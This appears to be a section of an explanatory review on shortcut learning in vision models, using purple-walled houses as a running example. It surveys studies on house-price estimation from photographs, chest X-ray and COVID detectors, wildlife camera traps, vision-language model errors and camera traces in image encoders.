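A preference for small weights can favour the purple rule. Suppose 950 of 1,000 houses fit the rule "purple means good, other colours mean bad", and 50 are exceptions. A model that uses only the kitchen has to separate all 1,000 houses into good and bad with kitchen features. A model that also uses purple can get the 950 right with one modest weight, and needs the kitchen features mainly for the 50 exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples takes larger weights, both for handwritten digits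 and for photographs. They don't prove why, but suspect that bigger collections contain more hard cases. Using purple can therefore keep the total size of the weights smaller, even though the kitchen features would be enough on their own.

They call this a geometric skew and prove limits on its effect. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions using intended features only, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. If the incidental feature takes the values +1 and −1 and the margin is 1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so repainting a house shifts its score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify a house that was exactly at the margin. With r = 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, so repainting shifts the score by at most 0.5 and the same house is still classified correctly.

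These theorems concern linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks. In those tasks, a classifier trained on a dataset with neither skew does not rely on the incidental feature, so the two skews appear to be the only causes. Real photographs add other causes, and Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that a single explanation or remedy will cover them all.

A bigger network can make the problem worse. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on the celebrity portraits and on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where most birds appeared against a matching background. They weighted the training examples so that each group, such as blond men or waterbirds on land, counted equally. On the portraits, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, while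 the large networks misclassified more than 60%. On the birds, the error in the worst group was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models big enough to fit all the training data. The average error fell as the models grew, so someone who checked only the average would have preferred the large ones.

The proposed explanation is that large models can memorise. A small model can't rely on the background without misclassifying birds on the wrong background, and the weighting penalises those errors heavily. A large model can use the background for most birds and memorise the exceptions. It could instead use the bird's appearance and memorise the birds that are hard to recognise. If 50 birds are on the wrong background and 200 are hard to recognise, using the background leaves fewer to memorise.

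Sagawa and colleagues tested this account on artificial data. If it is right, large models should do worse than small ones only when exceptions are rare and the incidental feature is less noisy than the intended one. They found this pattern, and when they made the groups the same size, larger models did better even in the worst group.

The experiment shows that weighting rare examples more heavily may stop working once a model can memorise them. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly on rare groups, so a smaller network would not necessarily be safe for an ordinary rating model. The networks were small by current standards, and both tasks had two classes, whereas ratings form a scale.

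### How easily can the network extract the feature?

Under all of these explanations, a network can rely on one feature even when another predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They vary the two independently.

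The researchers created artificial data in which the intended feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time. The incidental feature was no more predictive, but they made it more available by increasing its size in the input. They compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier, since even an optimal classifier may use a second feature to some extent. Networks relied on the more available feature more than the optimal classifier did, and sometimes relied more on it than on the intended feature even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this effect, but adding a single non-linear layer was enough to produce it, and it grew with the number of layers.

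The same thing happened with images that each contained a circle and a square, whose colours both helped predict the class. The researchers varied how much of the image each shape covered. When the circle was large enough, an image network favoured its colour even if the square's colour was the better predictor. This result is the most directly relevant to purple walls, which can fill half a photograph while a cracked worktop covers a few hundred pixels.

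On the bird photographs, networks relied on the background more than its usefulness for predicting the label justified. Cutting away part of the background or removing its colour made the networks better at classifying birds on the wrong background. Networks trained to identify faces labelled "attractive" also relied too heavily on smiles.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a simple rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The rule multiplies each feature's size in the input by the distance of its class averages from zero, measured in units of the feature's noise. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product. By this rule, a network becomes more sensitive to an incidental feature that is right 85% of the time than to an intended one that is right 90% of the time once the incidental feature is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations,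 and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity they study. The rule therefore gives the direction of the bias but is little guide to its strength in a network for photographs.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how a very wide network learns. By this measure, availability and predictivity are not independent, because availability rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the true label. In the bird photographs, the measure detected the shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label, but gave a low value to another that the network learned more slowly at first. A trainer who used it to search for purple walls might find only the shortcut that the network learns fastest and miss the others.

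Researchers have no agreed way to calculate availability from an image. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts Hermann and colleagues' two terms, notes that availability is much harder to define than predictivity. Researchers have variously called a feature simple if it varies slowly across the input, if a short program can compute it, or if a linear model can read it from a network before training. Large patches of wall colour are probably simple by all three definitions, but window frames might not be, because they are small and made of sharp edges. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that defining a shortcut requires comparing features. On that view, whether wall colour is a shortcut depends on what else the network could have learned from the same photographs.

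An informal experiment with text tested which of two features a model learns when both fit the labels equally well. The experimenter trained a small language model to separate Spanish code from English prose, so the language and the type of text coincided perfectly. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified by language. The experimenter repeated this for pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, with the model expected to use the stronger feature in each pair. Strengths fitted without a given pair still predicted the result for that pair 92% of the time.

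Language, which is present in every sentence, was among the strongest features, and whether the text contained a lie was among the weakest. The strengths changed considerably when the experimenter kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. If feature strengths in image models also depend on the training method, a trainer who had measured the strength of wall colour in one kind of model would have to measure it again after changing the method.

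## Do models of houses really do this?

Several research groups have trained models to estimate house prices partly from photographs, and the photographs usually make the estimates more accurate. Far fewer researchers have checked which features of the photographs their models rely on. One check, in Cambridge, suggests that a price model relied on cars outside the houses. No published experiment appears to have tested whether repainting the walls in a photograph changes the estimated price.

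### What photographs add to an estimate

In *Computer Vision and Real Estate* (2018), Glaeser, Kincaid and Naik studied homes sold in Boston between 2006 and 2015. They paired each sale with the Google Street View picture of the building taken closest to the sale date, and reduced each picture to 100 numbers that roughly encode its shapes, textures and colours. They then removed the part of the price explained by location and year of sale, and measured the share of the remaining variation that a model could explain (R²).

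Size, age, number of rooms and similar facts gave an R² of 0.31 on the sales used for fitting, and adding the photographs raised it to 0.328. When the researchers fitted the model on half the sales and tested it on the other half, the photographs raised R² only from 0.284 to 0.285. The photographs alone reached 0.092 in that test, so they do contain information about price, but the basic facts already supply nearly all of it. Interior photographs may add more. Adding them raised R² from 0.38 to 0.434 for 2,754 homes with pictures on the property website Zillow, but this was measured only on the sales used for fitting.

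*Take a Look Around* (Law, Paige and Russell, 2018) used one street photograph and one aerial photograph for each street in London. The street camera pointed along the road, so its pictures show the neighbourhood rather than any particular house. On a random 15% of streets held back for testing, adding both kinds of photograph to facts such as size, age and access to jobs raised R² from 0.807 to 0.847. Adding only the aerial photographs raised it to 0.845. In a separate test on the borough of Southwark, using a model trained without data from there, R² was lower but the photographs helped more, raising it from 0.690 to 0.765.

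*Vision-based Real Estate Price Estimation* (Poursaeed, Matera and Belongie, 2017) comes closest to describing a model trained on human ratings. Online workers saw one photograph of a room beside nine others and chose which of the nine were similarly luxurious. An algorithm used 10,000 comparisons to arrange the photographs on a map, with similarly luxurious rooms close together. The researchers identified eight levels on the map and chose an example photograph for each. Workers then sorted more photographs by matching them to the examples, and a neural network learned to predict their answers.

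The price model used the network's average luxury score for each type of room in a house, along with facts such as the house's size, its asking price and Zillow's own estimate. On 1,000 recently sold houses, the median error was 8.0% without photographs and 5.8% with them. Training all the parts together then lowered it to 5.6%. For a house that sold for $400,000, an 8.0% error is $32,000 and a 5.6% error is $22,400. A version trained directly on sale prices, without luxury ratings, had a median error of 6.4%. The ratings may have helped because the researchers had many more photographs with luxury ratings than with prices.

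Recent work uses vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text together. Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*, applied one such model, CLIP, to 52,917 Australian sales with about five photographs each. Adding photographs alone cut the root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, from 0.294 to 0.156 on a normalised scale. Adding written descriptions alone cut it to 0.158, and adding both cut it to 0.125.

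### More accurate, but for what reason?

Expressed as reductions in squared error, these gains from adding photographs are about 0.1% in Boston, 20% in London, 24% in Southwark and 72% in Australia. We should expect a larger gain in Australia because the listing photographs show the inside of the homes, which street pictures cannot. But two of the methods that Hossain and colleagues used for comparison handled location more carefully and reached errors of 0.201 and 0.183 without photographs. Part of the gain from photographs may therefore come from information about where the house is. A model can get this information from anything common in expensive districts, as purple walls were in the developer's flats.

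These accuracy figures don't show whether a model recognises good kitchens or identifies expensive districts by their paint. Both kinds of model would score well on a random split of the Australian sales, as they would on the held-out test on the developer's flats. The Australian price model receives the photographs as ten numbers that, according to the researchers, capture lighting and colour palette among other things, so it has some information about wall colour. Another input records only whether the listing includes a floor plan, which a seller can add without changing the house.

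The luxury ratings may be flawed because of how the photographs were collected. To find enough plain rooms, Poursaeed and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "ugly bedroom" and "ugly kitchen". Other photographs came from Houzz, a home-design website. If the search results were mostly amateur snapshots and the Houzz pictures mostly professional, the network could have learned to judge luxury partly by the quality of the photography, much as the Macalester students' model did with happy and sad rooms. The researchers did not test for this and left the effect of staging to future work.

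Testing a model in a different place is more informative than testing it on a random split. The Southwark result suggests that the London model had learned more than which streets were expensive. Law and colleagues write that the photographs cut the loss of accuracy in the new borough by two thirds, but in their own figures R² fell by 0.118 without photographs and by 0.082 with them, a reduction of about a third. Southwark is also in London, so a model could pass this test by learning a rule that holds across the city but fails elsewhere, such as in Leeds.

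Old windows may be an example. When the researchers ranked street photographs by how much they added to the predicted price, the top ones showed Georgian and Victorian buildings with large white sash windows on tree-lined streets. The bottom ones generally had smaller windows, wider roads and no greenery. The ranking doesn't show whether the windows themselves mattered, because they appeared alongside the trees and old brick. But Law and colleagues also describe an earlier system, by Arietta and colleagues, that used features such as roof and window types to identify places with high or low house prices. That system did not work well when moved from one American city to another.

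Glaeser and colleagues found a similar problem within a single city, Boston. They divided its neighbourhoods into a richer and a poorer half, trained a model on one half and tested it on both. Adding photographs slightly improved predictions in the half used for training but made them worse in the other. They conclude that the visual features that predict price in rich areas only add noise in poor ones, and vice versa. Overfitting may also have contributed, since each model had to fit 100 visual features with only part of the data. Either way, the premium a model gave the same façade would depend on which half it was trained on.

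### Hiding parts of the picture

In *Towards Accountability in Machine Learning Applications*, Wan and Lindenthal (2022) checked which parts of a picture their models relied on. They first asked experts what a model ought to use. Architects said that doors, windows, roof shape and building materials help show a house's age, and that trees and cars should be ignored. Estate agents, however, wanted to consider trees and expensive cars when judging value, as signs of a pleasant and prosperous neighbourhood.

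The researchers trained one model to sort Street View pictures of houses in Cambridge into seven architectural styles, from Georgian to contemporary, using labels supplied by architects. To train a second model, they predicted each house's sale price with a formula based on floor area, building volume, distance to the city centre, district and year, and calculated how far the real price was above or below the prediction. They divided the houses into five equal groups by this difference and trained the model to tell from the picture which group a house belonged to. The model was not very accurate. Its average F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, was 36%, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Adding its answers to the formula still reduced the typical error by 7%.

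To find out which parts of a picture mattered, they used a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works on one picture at a time:

1. The program divides the picture into patches of connected, similar pixels, such as a piece of roof or a stretch of sky.
2. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a different random set of patches hidden.
3. The model classifies every copy, and the program records how its output changes.
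4. The program fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.

A patch gets a large positive weight if hiding it lowers the probability the model gives its original answer. Suppose the model gives "postwar" a probability of about 0.8 when a piece of roof is visible and about 0.6 when it is hidden, whatever else is hidden. The roof patch then gets a weight of about 0.2. Wan and Lindenthal kept up to five patches with the highest weights in each picture and called them the interpretable area, which we can call the decisive area. LIME needs only the model's outputs, whereas many saliency maps use the network's internal calculations.

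Looking at thousands of such pictures one by one would be slow, so the researchers turned the result into a number. An object detector drew rectangles around the houses, windows, doors, trees and cars in 2,791 test pictures. For each type of object, they calculated

ratio = (object's share of the decisive area) ÷ (object's share of the whole picture)

If the decisive patches were scattered at random, the ratio would be about 1. Cars covered 4.5% of the average picture and 5.2% of the average decisive area for building age, a ratio of about 1.17. The researchers take a ratio above 1 as evidence that a model uses that type of object, and a ratio below 1 as evidence that it doesn't.

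| Object | Building age | Price, style not in the formula | Price, style in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Windows | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Doors | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Trees | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cars | 1.17 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The last two columns come from two versions of the price model. One version also included architectural style in its formula, so the model no longer had to get it from the picture. In that version, the ratio for windows was 1.02 instead of 1.36. This is good evidence that the test detects real differences in what a model uses. It also suggests that the version without style relied on windows mainly because they indicate style. The ratio for cars did not change, so the model was probably using cars for something other than style.

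The model correctly identified one house as postwar, but mainly from the roof of a passing black car. In a picture of another house, built between the wars, the five decisive patches included the roof, a window, the door and a car. When the researchers kept only the top three, the car remained but the window and door did not. The model classified this house correctly too, so an accuracy test would have counted both answers as correct.

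### Are the cars irrelevant?

Wan and Lindenthal had expected the building-age model to ignore cars, but a ratio of 1.17 suggested that it didn't. They considered whether cars might be informative after all, since some styles of house have room to park in front, and wealth may affect both the car people drive and the style of house they live in. They then checked whether the model was more accurate when it relied on cars, reasoning that if it wasn't, cars must be irrelevant to a building's age.

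Cars made up 4.9% of the decisive area in pictures that the model classified correctly and 6.1% in those it got wrong, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Wan and Lindenthal then ran a regression that also accounted for houses, windows, doors and trees. The coefficient for cars was −0.27, with a standard error of 0.31. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.3, so relying on cars could reduce accuracy, have no effect or modestly improve it. The regression is therefore too imprecise to establish their conclusion that cars are irrelevant because relying on them "is not associated with higher classification accuracy".

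A more precise estimate would still be flawed because it compares pictures of different houses. A car parked in front of a house hides part of the façade, so the model may have to rely on the car when the house is hard to classify. Its accuracy would then be lower in those pictures even if the car provided a little useful information. A fairer test would erase the car from a picture, fill in the wall behind it and see whether the model's answer improves.

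Accuracy is also the wrong test of whether a feature is relevant. By that test, purple paint in the developer's flats would be relevant, because a model that uses it predicts their prices better.

For price, Wan and Lindenthal welcomed the reliance on cars, writing that the model used such indirect cues "just as we hoped". They had reason to treat the two tasks differently, since whether a feature is incidental depends on the task, and estate agents had told them that cars indicate affluence. But the ratio does not show that the model had learned what the agents know, because it depends on whether a car lies in the decisive area, regardless of how expensive the car is. In both versions of the price model, the ratio for cars was lowest, at about 1.2, in the fifth price group, presumably the houses that sold for most relative to the formula. If expensive cars were the main cue for high prices,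 we might expect the ratio to be highest in that group.

The difference between 1.17 and 1.63 may also come partly from how the researchers calculated the averages. The ratios for building age match the average share of the decisive area divided by the average share of the picture. For price, the paper gives a standard deviation for each ratio, which suggests that the researchers calculated a ratio for every picture and then averaged them. These methods can give very different answers. Suppose one car fills 10% of its picture and 10% of the decisive area, and another fills 1% of its picture and 3% of the decisive area. The first method gives 6.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.18, while the second gives the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The price model may well have relied on cars more than the building-age model did, but these figures cannot show how much more.

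### Why purple paint would pass this test

LIME shows which patches affect the answer, but not which property of a patch is responsible. Suppose the price model adds £20,000 for a purple façade. Hiding patches of purple wall would lower the estimate, so LIME would mark them as decisive. They lie inside the detector's rectangle around the house, so the ratio for "house" would rise. Wan and Lindenthal would count this as a success, because they wanted the model to use the house and ignore its surroundings.

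Window frames would pass the test even more easily, because windows are among the features the model is supposed to use. The test can't distinguish a model that recognises rotten frames from one that adds a fixed sum whenever it detects white sashes. That would require showing the model the same house with different frames.

The test can also miss objects that nobody thought to name. None of its five categories covers the sky, the road, the fence or the house next door. In one example, the building-age model mistook a Georgian house for a Victorian one when the picture was taken from further back, and the decisive patches included a neighbour's wall and part of a cloudy sky. The researchers noticed this because they looked at that picture. If a model relied on clouds, the averages would show only a somewhat lower ratio for houses.

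Most of these problems come from using the test to find shortcuts it wasn't designed for. The test works on any image classifier and can reveal that a model is using the car outside the house. But the shortcuts that matter most to a house buyer, such as fresh paint or fashionable frames, are on the house itself.

### Changing the house, or only the photograph

The most direct test is to change one feature of a house and see whether the model's estimate changes. Glaeser and colleagues came fairly close to this by using houses that had actually changed. They trained a model on sales from before 2009 to predict prices from a building's location and appearance. They then applied it to photographs, taken in 2009 and 2014, of 1,025 homes whose owners had obtained permits for major remodelling in between, and of similar homes without permits.

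The price predicted from the photograph rose by 3% to 4% more for the remodelled homes than for the comparison homes, or about $16,000 to $22,000, depending on how the researchers matched the two groups. A regression with similar controls found no significant effect, so the result is not very secure. It suggests that the model responds to real improvements, which is what a trainer would want. But remodelling could mean anything from new cladding to an extra floor, and an owner who remodels may well repaint too, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the paint.

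In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) took 100 photographs of houses with similar prices and instructed an image-editing program to make each one more appealing without changing the house. Nine vision-language models then chose one photograph from each pair they were shown, with every pair presented in both orders to detect choices that depended on position. The experiment also covered hotels, products and job candidates. Across the four tasks, a single round of editing raised the probability that a model would choose a photograph by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and further rounds often raised it more.

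For houses, the recurring edits included twilight lighting, lush landscaping and the removal of clutter. When the researchers asked the editing program to apply only these changes, the models' choices moved closer to those for the fully edited versions. Twilight is clearly an incidental feature, because a house is worth no more at dusk. Landscaping is less clear, since buyers pay for a good garden. The researchers acknowledge that some of their edits add minor amenities, which could make it reasonable to prefer the edited picture.

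This is the closest match to the purple-wall experiment, but it measured choices, not prices. A choice shows which photograph was preferred, but not by how much. When two houses are otherwise similar, an edit that would add £50 to an estimate could decide the choice as easily as one that would add £50,000. The edits also changed several things at once, so the size of the effect can't be attributed to twilight or landscaping alone. The edits influenced people too. In an online study covering all four tasks, 154 participants chose original photographs about 30% of the time and edited ones about 60%. The models' preferences may therefore resemble those of the people whose pictures and captions they learned from.

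*Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values* (2026) suggests that such models may also respond to location. OpenAI's GPT scored the heritage value of Swedish buildings from street photographs, and it gave higher scores to buildings in Stockholm even when the researchers controlled for age. They regard this as bias, but Stockholm's buildings may be better than others of the same age. The researchers didn't edit the photographs to test whether location alone changed the scores, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

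Editing a single feature is technically possible. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) describes a method for doing this with street scenes, to study how people perceive cities. One program changes the chosen feature, and another checks the edited picture. The second program rejects the picture if the viewpoint has moved, a large object has appeared or vanished, or the requested change isn't visible. It allows slight colour shifts across the rest of the picture, because editing programs often cause them.

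Those shifts could seriously distort a test of wall colour by changing the price estimate on their own. To account for this, an experimenter could make two copies of each photograph of a white-walled room, one with the walls repainted purple and one with them repainted the same white. If the editing program introduces similar shifts in both copies, the difference between their estimated prices is the effect of purple walls on the model's estimate.

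## How common are such shortcuts in other vision models, including the newest?

Shortcuts are better documented in models that recognise animals, read chest X-rays or answer questions about photographs than in vision models applied to houses. In some experiments, the researchers planted the correlation themselves. Such experiments can show that a model will use a correlation, but not how often real data contain one. In other experiments, the correlation was already in the data.

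### Animals and their surroundings

Biologists leave cameras in the wild that take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures have nearly the same background, and each place has its own mix of species. Background and species are therefore correlated without anyone arranging it, so if one camera records mostly coyotes, a model can guess "coyote" from the bushes.

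Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much worse a classifier does in places it has not seen. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine new cameras. Of the pictures that contained animals, the network misclassified 19.1% at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones, so a held-out test at only the familiar places would have understated the error rate at new ones by more than half.

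The researchers then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removed most of the background. The error rates fell to 8.1% at familiar places and 19.6% at new ones, still more than twice as high, and the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11. The background probably accounts for part of the original gap, but cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which should reduce errors everywhere. Cameras also differ in angle, lighting and type of flash, so the experiment measures the combined effect of moving to a new place and can't isolate the background's share. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these pictures, together with others from the Serengeti, to test wildlife models on new regions.

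The Waterbirds dataset, which supplied the bird photographs in the earlier experiment on network size, isolates the effect of the background by deliberately correlating it with the type of bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one collection of photographs on land or water backgrounds from another, usually matching the background to the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst. It had classified all 56 exceptions correctly in training, presumably by memorising them.

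Some of the errors may come from wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. If a network correctly classifies one of them as a landbird in front of a forest, the test counts this as an error on a waterbird on land. The 60.0% therefore probably exaggerates how much the network relied on the background.

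### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Medical images provide stronger evidence of shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, and the software that labelled its X-rays also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

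The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one reached 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers also scored the two hospitals separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, and the network reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of the network's 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

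A second network, trained only to name the hospital, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of these two. It used a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but removing the token would not have prevented this. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

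Zech and colleagues found this correlation in real data, then deliberately varied it. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, a network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The improvement at those two hospitals is well established, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

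Early COVID-19 detectors had an even more reliable shortcut. Several teams had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this kind of dataset with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The resulting network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers introduced the correlation by copying how other teams had collected their data, not by planting it.

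A loss of accuracy can have other causes, so they also edited the X-rays, swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This establishes that the network was using the markers. The house-price studies lack this kind of counterfactual edit.

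Training on the Spanish data didn't solve the problem, although the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. That network also did well on held-out images from its own dataset and badly on images from the first. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked several COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found both in one collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the source of the Spanish positives. This is compatible with the Spanish network's failure, because a collection without these two differences can still contain others, and DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish negatives from a separate collection.

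They also warn that a model can pass a test on outside data while using a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If men test positive more often than women in both, a model can gain accuracy by using sex as a cue, without finding any sign of disease in the lungs. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of these detectors was "rare or nonexistent", so they probably did little direct harm.

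### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Large vision-language models learn from so many pictures and captions that nobody can list the correlations in their training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for spurious correlations in a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice picture questions from existing tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then reviewed these errors, proposed a misleading feature for each and kept 1,717 that seemed due to a spurious correlation. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

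To check a suspected feature, the researchers generated new pictures with and without it. For example, if a model had labeled the weather rainy because somebody was holding an umbrella, even though the sun was visible, they would generate ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without, and ask about the weather in each. They kept a pattern if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 patterns. In one, a model labels a person walking with ski poles as skiing, and in another, a model labels a person near a lake as wet.

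The check is fairly lenient. With ten pictures on each side, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. If a feature had no effect and each model got half of the pictures right, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 13% of comparisons, and in at least one of three independent models about a third of the time. Most of the 124 patterns are probably real, because people had already found them plausible, but a few may be due to chance.

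The researchers then tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, on the generated pictures that contained the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion weights | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
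| Llama 3.2, 90 billion weights | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion weights | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 23.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

On the original questions, every model did worse than guessing. The best two scored 37.9%, and the worst two, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaVA-1.6, scored 15.3%. GPT-4o scored low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that it got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer but imperfect test, because the researchers had used three of the models to help select the patterns. On these pictures, scores ranged from 23.4% for GPT-4o mini to 51.5% for o4-mini. Every model scored at least 30 points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

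The 124 patterns account for only 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors on the original tests, so these scores don't mean that shortcuts cause most mistakes. The true share is probably higher, because the reviewers may have rejected some genuine cases. The method also can't detect a shortcut that leads to the right answer, because it examines only errors. For example, a model that labels every image containing an umbrella "rainy" will usually be right.

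Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama and Qwen models on generated pictures for four-fifths of the patterns and tested them on the rest. Llama's score on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen's from 35.2% to 78.4%. But on ordinary questions, Llama's score fell from 73.4% to 56.8%, and Qwen's from 81.2% to 67.2%. When the researchers mixed ordinary questions into the training data, Llama scored 71.2% on the original questions and 64.7% on ordinary ones, while Qwen scored 64.8% on the original questions and 74.5% on ordinary ones.

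Yang and colleagues think the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general, and that they had relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. But in every generated training picture, the most striking feature pointed to a wrong answer, so the models may instead have learned to reject whatever answer that feature suggests. This rule would itself be a shortcut, and it would work on unseen patterns but fail on ordinary questions. Asking the fine-tuned models about people holding umbrellas in the rain would help to tell the two explanations apart.

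The newest models in this test date from spring 2025, so the scores may not apply to models released in 2026. Later evidence is less systematic. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models as still prone to spurious correlations, but cites a 2025 paper as evidence. Cherep and colleagues' 2026 experiment with edited house photographs suggests that incidental features still influence models, but it did not measure how often they cause errors.

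### Traces of the camera

Photographs also carry faint traces of the camera that took them and the software that saved them. Unlike an umbrella, these traces are usually invisible to people.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use, for traces of how a photograph was taken and processed. The researchers hid 95% of each photograph, so that little of the subject remained, and trained a simple linear classifier to name the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's numbers. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

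They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. An encoder had to match each picture to its partner from the other camera. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the picture being matched than when they came from the other type. One encoder was nearly perfect in the easier condition but found the right partner less than 85% of the time in the harder one. It sometimes rated two different scenes from the same type of camera as more alike than two pictures of the same scene.

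In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that encoders store this information because camera and processing traces correlate with the subject of a photograph, so an encoder can use them to predict the label or caption. They found such correlations in existing collections. In a large set of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

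They then planted a stronger correlation in ImageNet. JPEG, a common format for photographs, has settings that control how much detail a file loses. The researchers randomly assigned each class of object one of 22 combinations of these settings. They saved each image with its class's settings with probability p, and with random settings otherwise. When p was zero, a classifier could barely recover the JPEG settings from the trained network's numbers. As p rose, the classifier recovered them more easily, and the settings interfered more with the network's ability to recognise objects. The network also became more sensitive to traces the researchers had not manipulated, including those left by the camera's manufacturer.

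When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images that the researchers had saved in the same way as the training images. A trainer whose held-out test images shared the correlation would therefore have thought the network was improving.

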